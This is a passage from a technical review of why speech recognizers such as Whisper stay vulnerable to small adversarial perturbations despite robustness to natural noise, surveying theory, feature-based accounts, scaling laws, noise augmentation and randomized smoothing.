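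They differ more on whether training on natural perturbations helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise helped moderately, but Laugros and colleagues found no benefit from a mixture of ten perturbations that included Gaussian noise. Their attacks may have been too strong for any benefit to show, since PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero. If the boundary is flat, cutting the error rate in noise from 19% to 4%, roughly the change in the table, would only about double the distance to the nearest error. An attack that reaches well beyond the new distance would still succeed.

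In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for the mixed results on natural conditions. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, or high spatial frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad areas of light and dark. They found that training on Gaussian noise or on attacks made networks rely less on fine detail. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others, but it did much worse when the noise was at high frequencies.

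Frequency isn't a complete explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Whether adversarial training appears to help also depends on the score used. It raised average accuracy across all the distortions they tested from 77% to 81%. But when they divided each error rate by the ordinary network's error rate on the same distortion before averaging, the adversarially trained network did 8% worse.

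The evidence suggests that resistance to small adversarial perturbations is linked to resistance to Gaussian noise, but not to robustness in general. Accents, echoes and unfamiliar microphones don't resemble Gaussian noise, so a speech recognizer could get much better at handling all of them without any increase in the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

### Where the flat picture fails for speech

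Ford, Fawzi, Sutton and their colleagues all tested their theories on images. A speech recognizer differs from the flat-boundary model in at least four ways.

The model's decision boundary may curve too much for the guarantee of Fawzi and colleagues to apply. The guarantee requires the boundary to bend very little over the distance that the noise covers, and this condition is strictest for purely random noise. For a ten-second clip, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be at least 800,000 times the distance to the nearest error. Their rough measurements on images supported the condition for random subspaces of dimension $m = d/1000$, where it is much less strict than for a single random direction. Ford and colleagues also found an exception to their rule. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits had 78% accuracy in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary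 network, because its boundary was far from flat.

The speech results show a sign of this too. With one flat boundary, white noise can cause errors at most half the time on an input that the model gets right when clean. SpeechBrain's word error rate in white noise at 0 dB was 89%, so noise that loud must carry recordings across curved boundaries, or across several at once.

The spectrogram is another source of nonlinearity because it uses the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Added energy that barely changes the logarithm in a loud band can change it a great deal in a nearly silent one. At 40 dB, the perturbation is usually small compared with the speech around it, so a linear approximation may work. White noise at 0 dB overwhelms every quiet band, so the same approximation may predict its effect poorly.

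Carlini and Wagner tested directly whether DeepSpeech behaves linearly. If a model were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and one long step along it would work as well as many short ones. They found that a single step could make the transcript wrong but couldn't produce a chosen sentence. The loss on the target sentence fell at first, then leveled off far above the value needed. They attributed this to the front end, which resembled Whisper's, and to the many steps of DeepSpeech's recurrent network. Whisper has no recurrent network, so the result may not fully apply to it.

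Natural noise is also rarely white. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, worked out the correction for Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that the total variance is 1, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ becomes

$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}.$$

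Suppose all the noise energy is spread evenly over a tenth of the directions. If $w$ lies entirely within that tenth, the noise is $\sqrt{10}$ times as strong along $w$ as white noise of equal energy, and the gap for the ten-second clip shrinks from 45 to 35 dB. If $w$ lies entirely outside that tenth, the noise does no harm at any volume. Café chatter occupies much the same frequencies as the speech a recognizer has to follow, so the gap could well be smaller for chatter than for white noise.

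Finally, a transcript contains many words, each of which can be right or wrong. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) give this as one reason why a defense with guarantees for classifiers is hard to apply to speech. The illustration is slightly better if each of 25 words in the ten-second clip has its own flat boundary at distance $D$. The words occur at different times, so we can assume that the shortest paths to their errors are at right angles to one another. An attacker then needs a perturbation of length $D\sqrt{k}$ to cause errors in $k$ words.

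If white noise makes 34% of the words wrong, about the rate for Whisper large, each boundary is $0.41s$ away. To cause the same word error rate, an attacker must cross eight or nine boundaries, which takes a perturbation of about $1.2s$. That is 50 dB below the noise, so this version overestimates the measured gap by about 10 dB. The measured gap may be smaller because PGD didn't find the best perturbations, or because the boundaries curve away from the clean recording. The estimate also ignores the decoder's compounding errors, which could spread the damage from either kind of noise.

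The comparison between Whisper and SpeechBrain is a more serious problem for the flat picture. If the boundary is flat, then at a fixed error rate, a model that tolerates noise twice as loud has its nearest error twice as far away, so training that helps against white noise should help equally against attacks. But after adjusting for model size, Whisper did far better than SpeechBrain in white noise and no better under attack. High dimension can explain why optimized perturbations are so much more efficient than random noise, but it can't explain why training on web audio improved resistance only to random noise.

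## Why more varied recordings do not teach resistance to attack

If high dimension can't explain why web audio helped against only one kind of noise, the reason may be that training determines some of a model's behavior and leaves the rest undetermined. Nearly all the experiments on this question used image classifiers, so most of what follows about speech is inference.

### What a low average loss leaves open

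Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss over the recordings in its training set. If these include interviews recorded beside a road, the model can learn to transcribe speech over traffic noise. But the set contains no perturbations computed from the model's own gradients, so training has little direct effect on how the model responds to them.

Suppose a linear model's output is $w \cdot x$, and no training recording has a component along some direction $u$. For each recording, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of $x$, so training leaves $w \cdot u$ at its random starting value. An attacker can shift the output by adding a small multiple of $u$ to a recording. Training on more recordings with no component along $u$ doesn't change $w \cdot u$ at all, although a training method that shrinks all the weights would reduce it.

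Real recordings contain at least a trace of noise in every direction, but quiet noise constrains the model very weakly. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can move a ten-second clip the full distance $\epsilon$ along a fixed direction, while white noise of length $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of only $\epsilon/400$ along that direction. To move the clip as far, the noise would have to land 400 standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability of about one in $10^{34{,}746}$. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio contain about 245 million ten-second stretches. If each carried fresh noise of this strength, the largest shift along that direction would be about 6 standard deviations, or 1.4% of the shift the perturbation causes. Doubling that largest shift would take about $10^{30}$ stretches.

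Louder white noise pushes a recording further, but it would need an SNR of −12 dB, or 16 times the energy of the speech, to match a 40 dB perturbation in about one clip in six. A recording that noisy is also far from the clean one, and a network with curved decision boundaries can perform well near one and badly near the other.

This may be how Whisper learned to cope with loud noise without gaining resistance to faint attacks. Gong and colleagues found that its encoder represents the type of background sound, so Whisper could recognize hissy speech as a familiar condition and transcribe it in a way specific to that condition. A 40 dB perturbation leaves the recording nearly clean, so what Whisper learned from hissy speech may not apply. This conjecture would explain the comparison with SpeechBrain, which a single flat boundary cannot explain.

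### Faint cues that predict the label

A model may also depend on real patterns in the data that people can't perceive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

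It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an attacker can alter the input so that the feature indicates a wrong label. Minimizing the average loss does not discourage a model from using such features, because a useful feature lowers the loss whether or not it is robust.

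A cue too faint to hear can reliably distinguish two words. Suppose a clip has 160,000 samples, and one word shifts each sample by 1% of its ordinary variation in a fixed pattern, while the other word produces the reverse pattern. If the samples vary independently, adding up the evidence from all of them identifies the word 99.997% of the time. An attacker can turn one word's pattern into the other's by shifting each sample by 2% of its ordinary variation. Real audio samples aren't independent, but faint cues spread over many of them could work the same way.

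Ilyas and colleagues looked for such cues in photographs by rebuilding the training set. They started with a classifier that adversarial training had made fairly resistant to attack. For each training image, they took another image at random, adjusted its pixels until the classifier's last internal layer gave nearly the same output as for the original, and gave it the original's label. The new set should keep the cues that the resistant classifier uses and make the others useless. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test images and fairly resistant to attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

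In another experiment, they made the visible cues misleading. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures look normal but have the wrong labels. They trained new networks on such sets and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
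|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a fixed wrong class for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will call the test dogs cats. The 43.7% accuracy in the last row means that the network learned something true about cats from perturbations that people can't see.

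### Replies to the feature account

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the perturbations could have carried faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only provably robust features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the set with random classes, compared with 10% for guessing, so some of the accuracy in that row comes from robust features. With fixed wrong classes, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the accuracy in the last row.

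*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks use no such features. The method searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten similar networks still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8%. For ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. A network trained on the resulting mislabelled images got 2.5% of the normal test images right, against 23.7% with PGD, so the perturbations evidently contained nothing useful to learn.

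In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They claim only that fixing a model's "bugs" wouldn't be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. Later work still recognizes both kinds. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the mislabelled-image experiment on five medical collections, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

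Nakkiran's other demonstration is relevant to weak supervision because it concerns wrong labels. The task was to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. A network trained for only one pass over the data was robust.

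Whisper's training transcripts contain errors, but the original models were trained for only two or three passes over a huge dataset, so they probably memorized few of those errors. Recognizers trained on LibriSpeech's careful transcripts are also easy to attack. Memorized transcript errors are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Whisper's vulnerability.

A newer theory, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), explains adversarial examples without relying on faint cues in the data. It attributes them to networks storing more features than they have internal dimensions. The directions that represent these features then overlap, so each feature slightly activates others. In ordinary data, few features are active at once, and the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many overlapping features together so that their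 small effects add up on one target.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 tiny networks to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, which controls how many features a network stores. Vulnerability generally rose with how much the stored features overlapped, even though every feature in the data was genuine rather than a faint cue for something else. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and overlap. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test the causal link in only one direction, from adversarial training to less overlap, and had to measure overlap indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training reduces overlap because it makes a network drop its non-robust features.

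Under the superposition account, training a Whisper-type model on more varied audio could even make it more vulnerable to attack if a network of fixed size has to store more features. Larger networks would have more room for these features, which fits the tendency of larger Whisper models to lose less accuracy under attack, but many other theories would fit it too.

### Signs of shared cues in speech

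If non-robust features make a model vulnerable to attack, training on more varied recordings should remove only some of them. A cue in the highest frequencies fails on telephone calls, so a model trained on calls as well as studio recordings should rely on it less. A cue that survives every real microphone, room and file format stays useful, and more natural recordings will reinforce it. Whisper should therefore have some, but not all, of the weaknesses of a model trained on audiobooks.

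The theory also predicts that recognizers trained on similar speech will learn similar cues, so that a perturbation computed on one will fool another. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested this in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They optimized targeted perturbations for 85 LibriSpeech recordings on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, at an average SNR of 30 dB, and fed the perturbed recordings unchanged to 12 other recognizers.

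| Other recognizers | Number | Match with the attacker's sentence | Error rate on the correct transcript (capped at 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pre-trained on similar audiobooks | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pre-trained on other or mixed speech | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| Trained without self-supervision | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Ruining another model's transcript worked on all 12 models, but making another model output a chosen sentence worked well only when both models had learned from similar audio by self-supervision. Olivier and colleagues attribute the difference to how many features two models share. Controlling a whole sentence requires many shared features, and two self-supervised models share more because their training encourages them to learn nearly everything about the sound. In a smaller test, they tried only to add the word "But" at the start of a transcript.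 These perturbations transferred 18% of the time between five models trained without self-supervision, whereas earlier attempts to transfer whole sentences between such models had all failed.

These results fit the feature account but don't establish it. Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap, which they say would be difficult, and the recognizers did not include Whisper. Models with similar designs might also share weaknesses unrelated to useful cues. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only in supervised training. If that were true of speech, self-supervised recognizers should share fewer of these features, yet perturbations transferred best between those models.

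Another way to test the idea is to remove the suspected cues. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) describes small-vocabulary recognizers trained and run on audio without its high frequencies or its fastest changes. Filtering out the high frequencies didn't reduce accuracy on clean speech, so those frequencies evidently weren't necessary for recognition. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often, but that may be because the filter deleted the perturbations, and the tests didn't include an attacker who adapts to it.

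A more decisive experiment would adapt Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled training set to speech. Researchers would perturb each recording until a recognizer transcribed it as a different sentence, label the perturbed recording with that sentence, and train a new recognizer on the results. If the new recognizer could transcribe normal speech even moderately well, the perturbations would have to contain genuine cues to the words.

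### Errors outside the range of real data

Another explanation is that attacks push an input into a region where real data never falls, so training has not set a correct answer there. This is hard to test on photographs or speech, because nobody can say exactly which images or recordings count as real. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by training a network to decide whether a computer-drawn curve crosses itself. A program turned a list of settings into a 60-by-60-pixel image and computed the correct answer, so they could make as much perfectly labelled data as they wanted.

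A network trained on 66 million images, with none repeated, classified 98.75% of new images correctly, compared with 89.35% after training on about 33,000 images. But changing the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered its accuracy to 12.86%. The best attack that could change only the drawing program's settings, so that every altered image was still a possible drawing, lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. The curves it caused the network to misclassify tended to be nearly ambiguous.

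Kindermans and Staats then added white noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to the training images. Along any one direction, this noise moves an image by 0.15 or more about 3% of the time, so training regularly includes changes of that size. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%.

The network remained open to attack even with near-unlimited, correctly labelled training data from the right distribution. On this account, a Whisper-type model should resist an attacker who can make only realistic changes, such as a different room or speaker, much better than one who can alter every sample of the waveform. Running the same test on speech would require a voice synthesizer with adjustable settings, so that an attacker could search through real-sounding speech.

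Noise training would be harder to apply to long recordings. To give a 40 dB perturbation in a ten-second clip the same 3% coverage, the white noise would need more than four times the energy of the speech, an SNR of about −7 dB. Kindermans and Staats saw a sign of this difficulty when they doubled the width and height of their images. Under an attack of the same strength per pixel, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 92.84% on the smaller images to 88.52% on the larger ones, even though the ordinary network's accuracy without an attack was higher on the larger images.

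Both theories can be true, since a network could respond to a genuine but faint cue when an attacker makes it stronger than it ever is in real data. The curve experiment doesn't distinguish between them, because Kindermans and Staats didn't test whether a new network could learn anything from their perturbations.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how far a classifier's categories extend beyond real images. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a class with at least 90% confidence, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10. Among 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had smaller categories, but even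 the best filled about 250 dimensions.

They found the same with CLIP, which is the closest of these models to Whisper because it was trained on a vast collection of images and captions from the web. Its categories filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a meaningless string of letters gave a category as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". Training on broad web data had not confined the categories to images that resemble real ones.

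Salvatore and colleagues believe these oversized categories are the fundamental cause of adversarial examples, but their measurement can't quite show this. The search stopped as soon as it reached the required confidence, so if a tiny change was enough, the results stayed almost as varied as the random starting images. A high dimension may therefore be partly another measure of how easily small changes fool the network.

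### Whether enough data or parameters would solve it

A more hopeful explanation is that models could learn resistance in the ordinary way but haven't seen enough examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than accurate learning. In their main model, each input is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z,$$

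where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $\theta$ is a fixed pattern of $d$ numbers with a typical size of 1, and $z$ is white noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is about $d^{1/4}$, or 20 for the ten-second clip, so it hides every individual entry of the pattern.

A classifier can estimate the pattern by averaging $y \cdot x$ over $n$ examples. The estimate is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each entry. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, and a single example is enough for 99% accuracy if the noise is slightly below that level. But an attacker who can change each entry by $\epsilon$ can line up all $d$ changes with the errors. Ignoring constants, this lowers the classifier's score by $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the correct pattern contributes about $d$. The classifier holds out only if

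$$n > \epsilon^2 \sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of examples therefore grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is 400 for the clip. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. However, the number of extra examples needed depends heavily on the data, so there is no general factor by which Whisper's training set falls short. If every pixel is either black or white, for example, rounding removes small perturbations, and one example is again enough.

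Their experiments showed the same gap. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did as the training data grew. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attack on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. Because the best resistance came from adversarial training, these experiments show that adversarial training benefits from more data. They don't show that ordinary training would eventually produce resistance. Ordinary training does so in the simple mathematical model, where plain averaging is enough, but the network trained on 66 million drawn curves shows that this isn't true of neural networks in general.

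In speech, the wav2vec 2.0 models trained on over 60 times as much audio were no harder to attack. This is weak evidence against the idea that enough data would make models resistant, because if resistance required 400 times as much audio, these models would still not have had enough.

The size of the model may also set a limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ examples of dimension $d$, they proved that, up to constants and logarithms,

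$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, although about $n$ are enough if the fit need not be smooth. This is because a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$.

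The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Small changes in the parameters make small changes in the function, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without this.
- The labels contain some randomness, and the model fits them better than the true pattern alone would allow.

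Whisper's training set has about 82 million 30-second segments of 480,000 samples each, so $nd$ is about 25,000 times the number of parameters in the largest model. Taken literally, the law would rule out a smooth Whisper, and adding more hours to a model of the same size would increase the shortfall in parameters. But speech varies in far fewer ways than its number of samples suggests. With an effective dimension of 100, $nd$ would be only about five times the number of parameters in the largest model. Bubeck and Sellke made a similar estimate for ImageNet, suggesting that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but called the estimate highly speculative.

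The last assumption is the most doubtful for Whisper. It requires the model to memorize some of the errors in its training transcripts, which is unlikely after so few passes over the data. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid the law's conclusion. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to data that arrives in a dependent sequence, both of which bring it closer to speech. Even where the law applies, it gives only a minimum model size. A model with enough parameters could fit the data smoothly, but the proof does not show that ordinary training would find that fit.

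## What noise training and randomized smoothing add

Deliberately adding noise makes recognizers somewhat more resistant to attack, which training on more varied recordings has not done. Developers can add noise to the training audio, or to each recording just before the model transcribes it. Adding it before transcription somewhat reduces accuracy on clean speech, but the loss is smaller for models that already cope well with noise, so Whisper's natural robustness is indirectly useful against attacks.

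### Noise in the training audio

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained three versions of each of four SpeechBrain recognizers on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They left the audio unchanged for the first version and varied its speed by 5% for the second. For the third, they varied the speed, mixed in background noise and added echo to a tenth of the files. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack against each of the 12 models, using 300 recordings per model.

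The table compares the versions trained on unchanged audio with those trained on audio altered with noise, echo and speed changes. The two sequence-to-sequence models are recurrent encoder-decoder networks with different vocabularies and language models.

| Model | WER on noisy speech | Attack success | Extra loudness the attack needed | Flat-boundary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 0.3 dB | 0.1 dB |
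| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 2.7 dB | 2.9 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 3.4 dB | 2.4 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 1.3 dB | 0.4 dB |

The effect of noise training on adversarial robustness varied widely between models, although Pizzi and colleagues conclude that it improves robustness "across the board". In one sequence-to-sequence model, the attack succeeded on 222 recordings instead of 265, too large a difference for the choice of recordings to explain. In the other, it succeeded on only seven fewer. The transformer and wav2vec 2.0 still produced the attacker's sentence every time, and even the most resistant model did so for about three quarters of the recordings.

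The two models that improved most in noise also improved most under attack. Noise training barely helped the transformer in noise, so the 100% success rate of attacks on it is weak evidence about whether better noise robustness would have protected it.

The last column applies the flat-boundary formula. As training lowers the error rate in noise, $\mu$, the smallest harmful perturbation should grow by

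$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mu_{\text{after}})}{\Phi^{-1}(\mu_{\text{before}})}\ \text{dB}.$$

The predictions are within about 1 dB of the measurements. This is a crude check, because the noise wasn't white and the formula applies to causing any error, not to forcing a chosen sentence. The prediction also fails badly in one case. Training with speed changes alone raised the perturbation needed to attack wav2vec 2.0 by 4.5 dB, although it hardly affected the model's errors in noise. Most of that gain disappeared when noise and echo were added to the training. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as some of the effects in the table.

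A project page for a revised version of the study, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, gives four samples from two other attacks. The noise-trained model made fewer errors than the model without augmentation on all four, but they were selected for a demonstration.

These results are compatible with Whisper showing no gain in adversarial robustness. On Whisper small, making a perturbation 5 dB louder raised WER by 13 or 14 points, so 3 dB of added resistance would lower WER by about 8 points. Olivier and Raj could easily have missed a difference of that size with only 75 recordings. Pizzi and colleagues also tested only targeted attacks, which Whisper did resist somewhat better than SpeechBrain. Training on noisy audio may well have given Whisper a few decibels of resistance, but that is far too little to stop a 40 dB perturbation.

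Noise robustness can help an attacker. *ALIF* (2024) describes a black-box attack that starts with a spoken command and distorts it until people no longer notice the command but the recognizer still transcribes it. If a recognizer tolerates more distortion, the attacker can distort the command further. Among five commercial recognizers, those that handled noise better appeared more vulnerable to this attack, though five is too few to establish a trend.

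### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing adds noise when the model is used. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. Given a classifier $f$, they define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the most common answer over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x + n) = c\big),$$

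where $n$ is Gaussian white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per sample. If $f$ gives the right answer for a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of $g$.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and some copies that $f$ classified correctly may now cross into a region of errors. Among all classifiers that were right for a fraction $p$ of the original copies, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its fraction of right answers falls to

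$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $p$ is 99%, a perturbation of length $\sigma$ reduces this fraction to 91%, and one of length $2\sigma$ reduces it to 63%. The fraction falls to one half at $2.33\sigma$, which is the guaranteed radius. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the proof requires no assumptions about the network.

This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary, and for an ordinary classifier it only estimates the distance to the nearest error. Smoothing makes that distance a guaranteed minimum, because an isolated error affects too few of the noisy copies to change the vote.

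Cohen and colleagues also showed that smoothing does not help a classifier with a flat boundary, because the vote always agrees with the original classifier and the nearest error stays where it was. Smoothing can therefore improve resistance only where the boundary bends or errors lie in small pockets.

More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, with noise of 0.25 per pixel value, the smoothed network classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Guaranteeing a radius of 3 required noise of 1.0, at which the network classified 44% of images correctly, and only 12% both correctly and with that radius. The network also had to be trained on noisy images, since one trained only on clean images may not recognize what the noisy copies show. Measuring $p$ precisely took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds per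 image, although 100 copies and 0.15 seconds were enough for a prediction.

### Voting on transcripts

A classifier chooses among a fixed set of labels, so it often gives noisy copies of an input the same label, but a speech recognizer rarely gives them the same transcript. In their 2021 study of smoothing for speech, Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with noise 15 dB below the speech. Voting among whole transcripts is then little better than picking one at random.

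They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program built to combine the output of several recognizers. It aligns the transcripts by word and timing, then picks the most frequent word at each position. With noise of 0.02 (on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1), the CTC recognizer DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 63% on a single noisy copy, 69% after a vote among 100 sentences and 50% after a word vote among 16 copies. Fine-tuning DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech first lowered the WER much more, to 16% on a single copy and 12% with the word vote.

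Olivier and Raj tested the parts of this defense separately on 100 recordings. The results below are for noise of 0.01. The last column gives the average SNR of the perturbations in a targeted attack, and a lower SNR means a better defense.

| Defense of DeepSpeech2 | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 35 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 27 dB |
| Fine-tuning on noise | 12% | 50% | 19 dB |
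| Noise before recognition | 34% | 58% | 15 dB |
| Both | 11% | 30% | 14 dB |
| Both, with a word vote | 9% | 31% | 14 dB |

By itself, fine-tuning on white noise forced the attacker to use a perturbation 8 dB louder, a larger gain than any in Pizzi and colleagues' table. The studies use different models and average SNR differently, but the gain is consistent with the theoretical link between white noise and small perturbations. Adding noise to the audio before recognition did little against PGD until the model had also learned to transcribe noisy speech. The word vote recovered some accuracy on clean recordings but gave no extra protection at 35 dB.

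Olivier and Raj also adapted the guarantee to transcripts by turning recognition into a yes-or-no question. They fix a sentence and an error limit, and a noisy transcript passes if its WER against that sentence is below the limit. If a fraction $p$ of transcripts pass, then more than half will still pass after any perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The guarantee covers individual noisy transcripts, not the combined transcript that ROVER produces. Verifying it would take tens of thousands of runs per recording, which they considered infeasible for a large recognizer.

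### The test on Whisper

Whisper already performs well in white noise, so Olivier and Raj tried randomized smoothing on Whisper base without fine-tuning. The table shows word error rates.

| Added noise | No attack | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Noise of 0.02 removes most of the damage from the 40 dB attack, but nearly triples the error rate on clean speech. Noise of 0.03 gives worse transcripts in every column. The 40 dB perturbation then adds 9 points to the error rate instead of 12, but the noise itself causes more errors than it prevents.

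Whisper's natural robustness to noise helps it tolerate smoothing. The same noise of 0.02 raised the clean error rate of DeepSpeech2 to 72% without fine-tuning, so smoothing alone would have been useless for that model. Larger Whisper models make fewer errors in white noise than Whisper base, so smoothing should reduce their accuracy less, although Olivier and Raj didn't test this.

### What is guaranteed and what is only observed

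The guarantee for such a recording is small. A ten-second clip with 160,000 samples and a root-mean-square level of 0.05 has length $0.05 \times 400 = 20$. That level is plausible because Olivier and Raj report that noise of 0.02 is 7 to 11 dB below most of their recordings. If 99% of noisy transcripts pass the chosen error limit, the guaranteed radius is $0.02 \times 2.33 = 0.047$. The clip's length is about 430 times this radius, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 53 dB below the speech.

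In decibels, with $d$ samples, the calculation becomes

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{guaranteed}} = \text{SNR}_{\text{noise}} + 10 \log_{10} d - 20 \log_{10} \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

or $8.0 + 52.0 - 7.3 = 52.7$ dB. Every doubling of the recording's length weakens the guarantee by 3 dB relative to the speech. To cover a 40 dB perturbation with the same noise, the share of failing transcripts would have to fall from 1% to less than one in $10^{23}$. With the share still at 1%, the noise would need about three times the energy of the speech.

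Measured guarantees for audio follow the same formula. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) smoothed a classifier that recognizes spoken keywords in one-second clips in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. With noise of 0.02, the median guarantee was 65.9 dB below the signal. They had scaled the clips to a much higher level, which left the noise 34 dB below the speech, so the formula gives $34.0 + 42.0 - 10.1 = 65.9$ dB. At least half the clips reached the largest radius that can be proved from 10,000 copies at their confidence level, which requires all the copies to get the same label.

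Park and colleagues also warn that a guarantee applies only where the noise is added. Adding noise to the spectrogram protects against changes to the spectrogram, but the resulting radius doesn't translate into a limit on changes to the sound.

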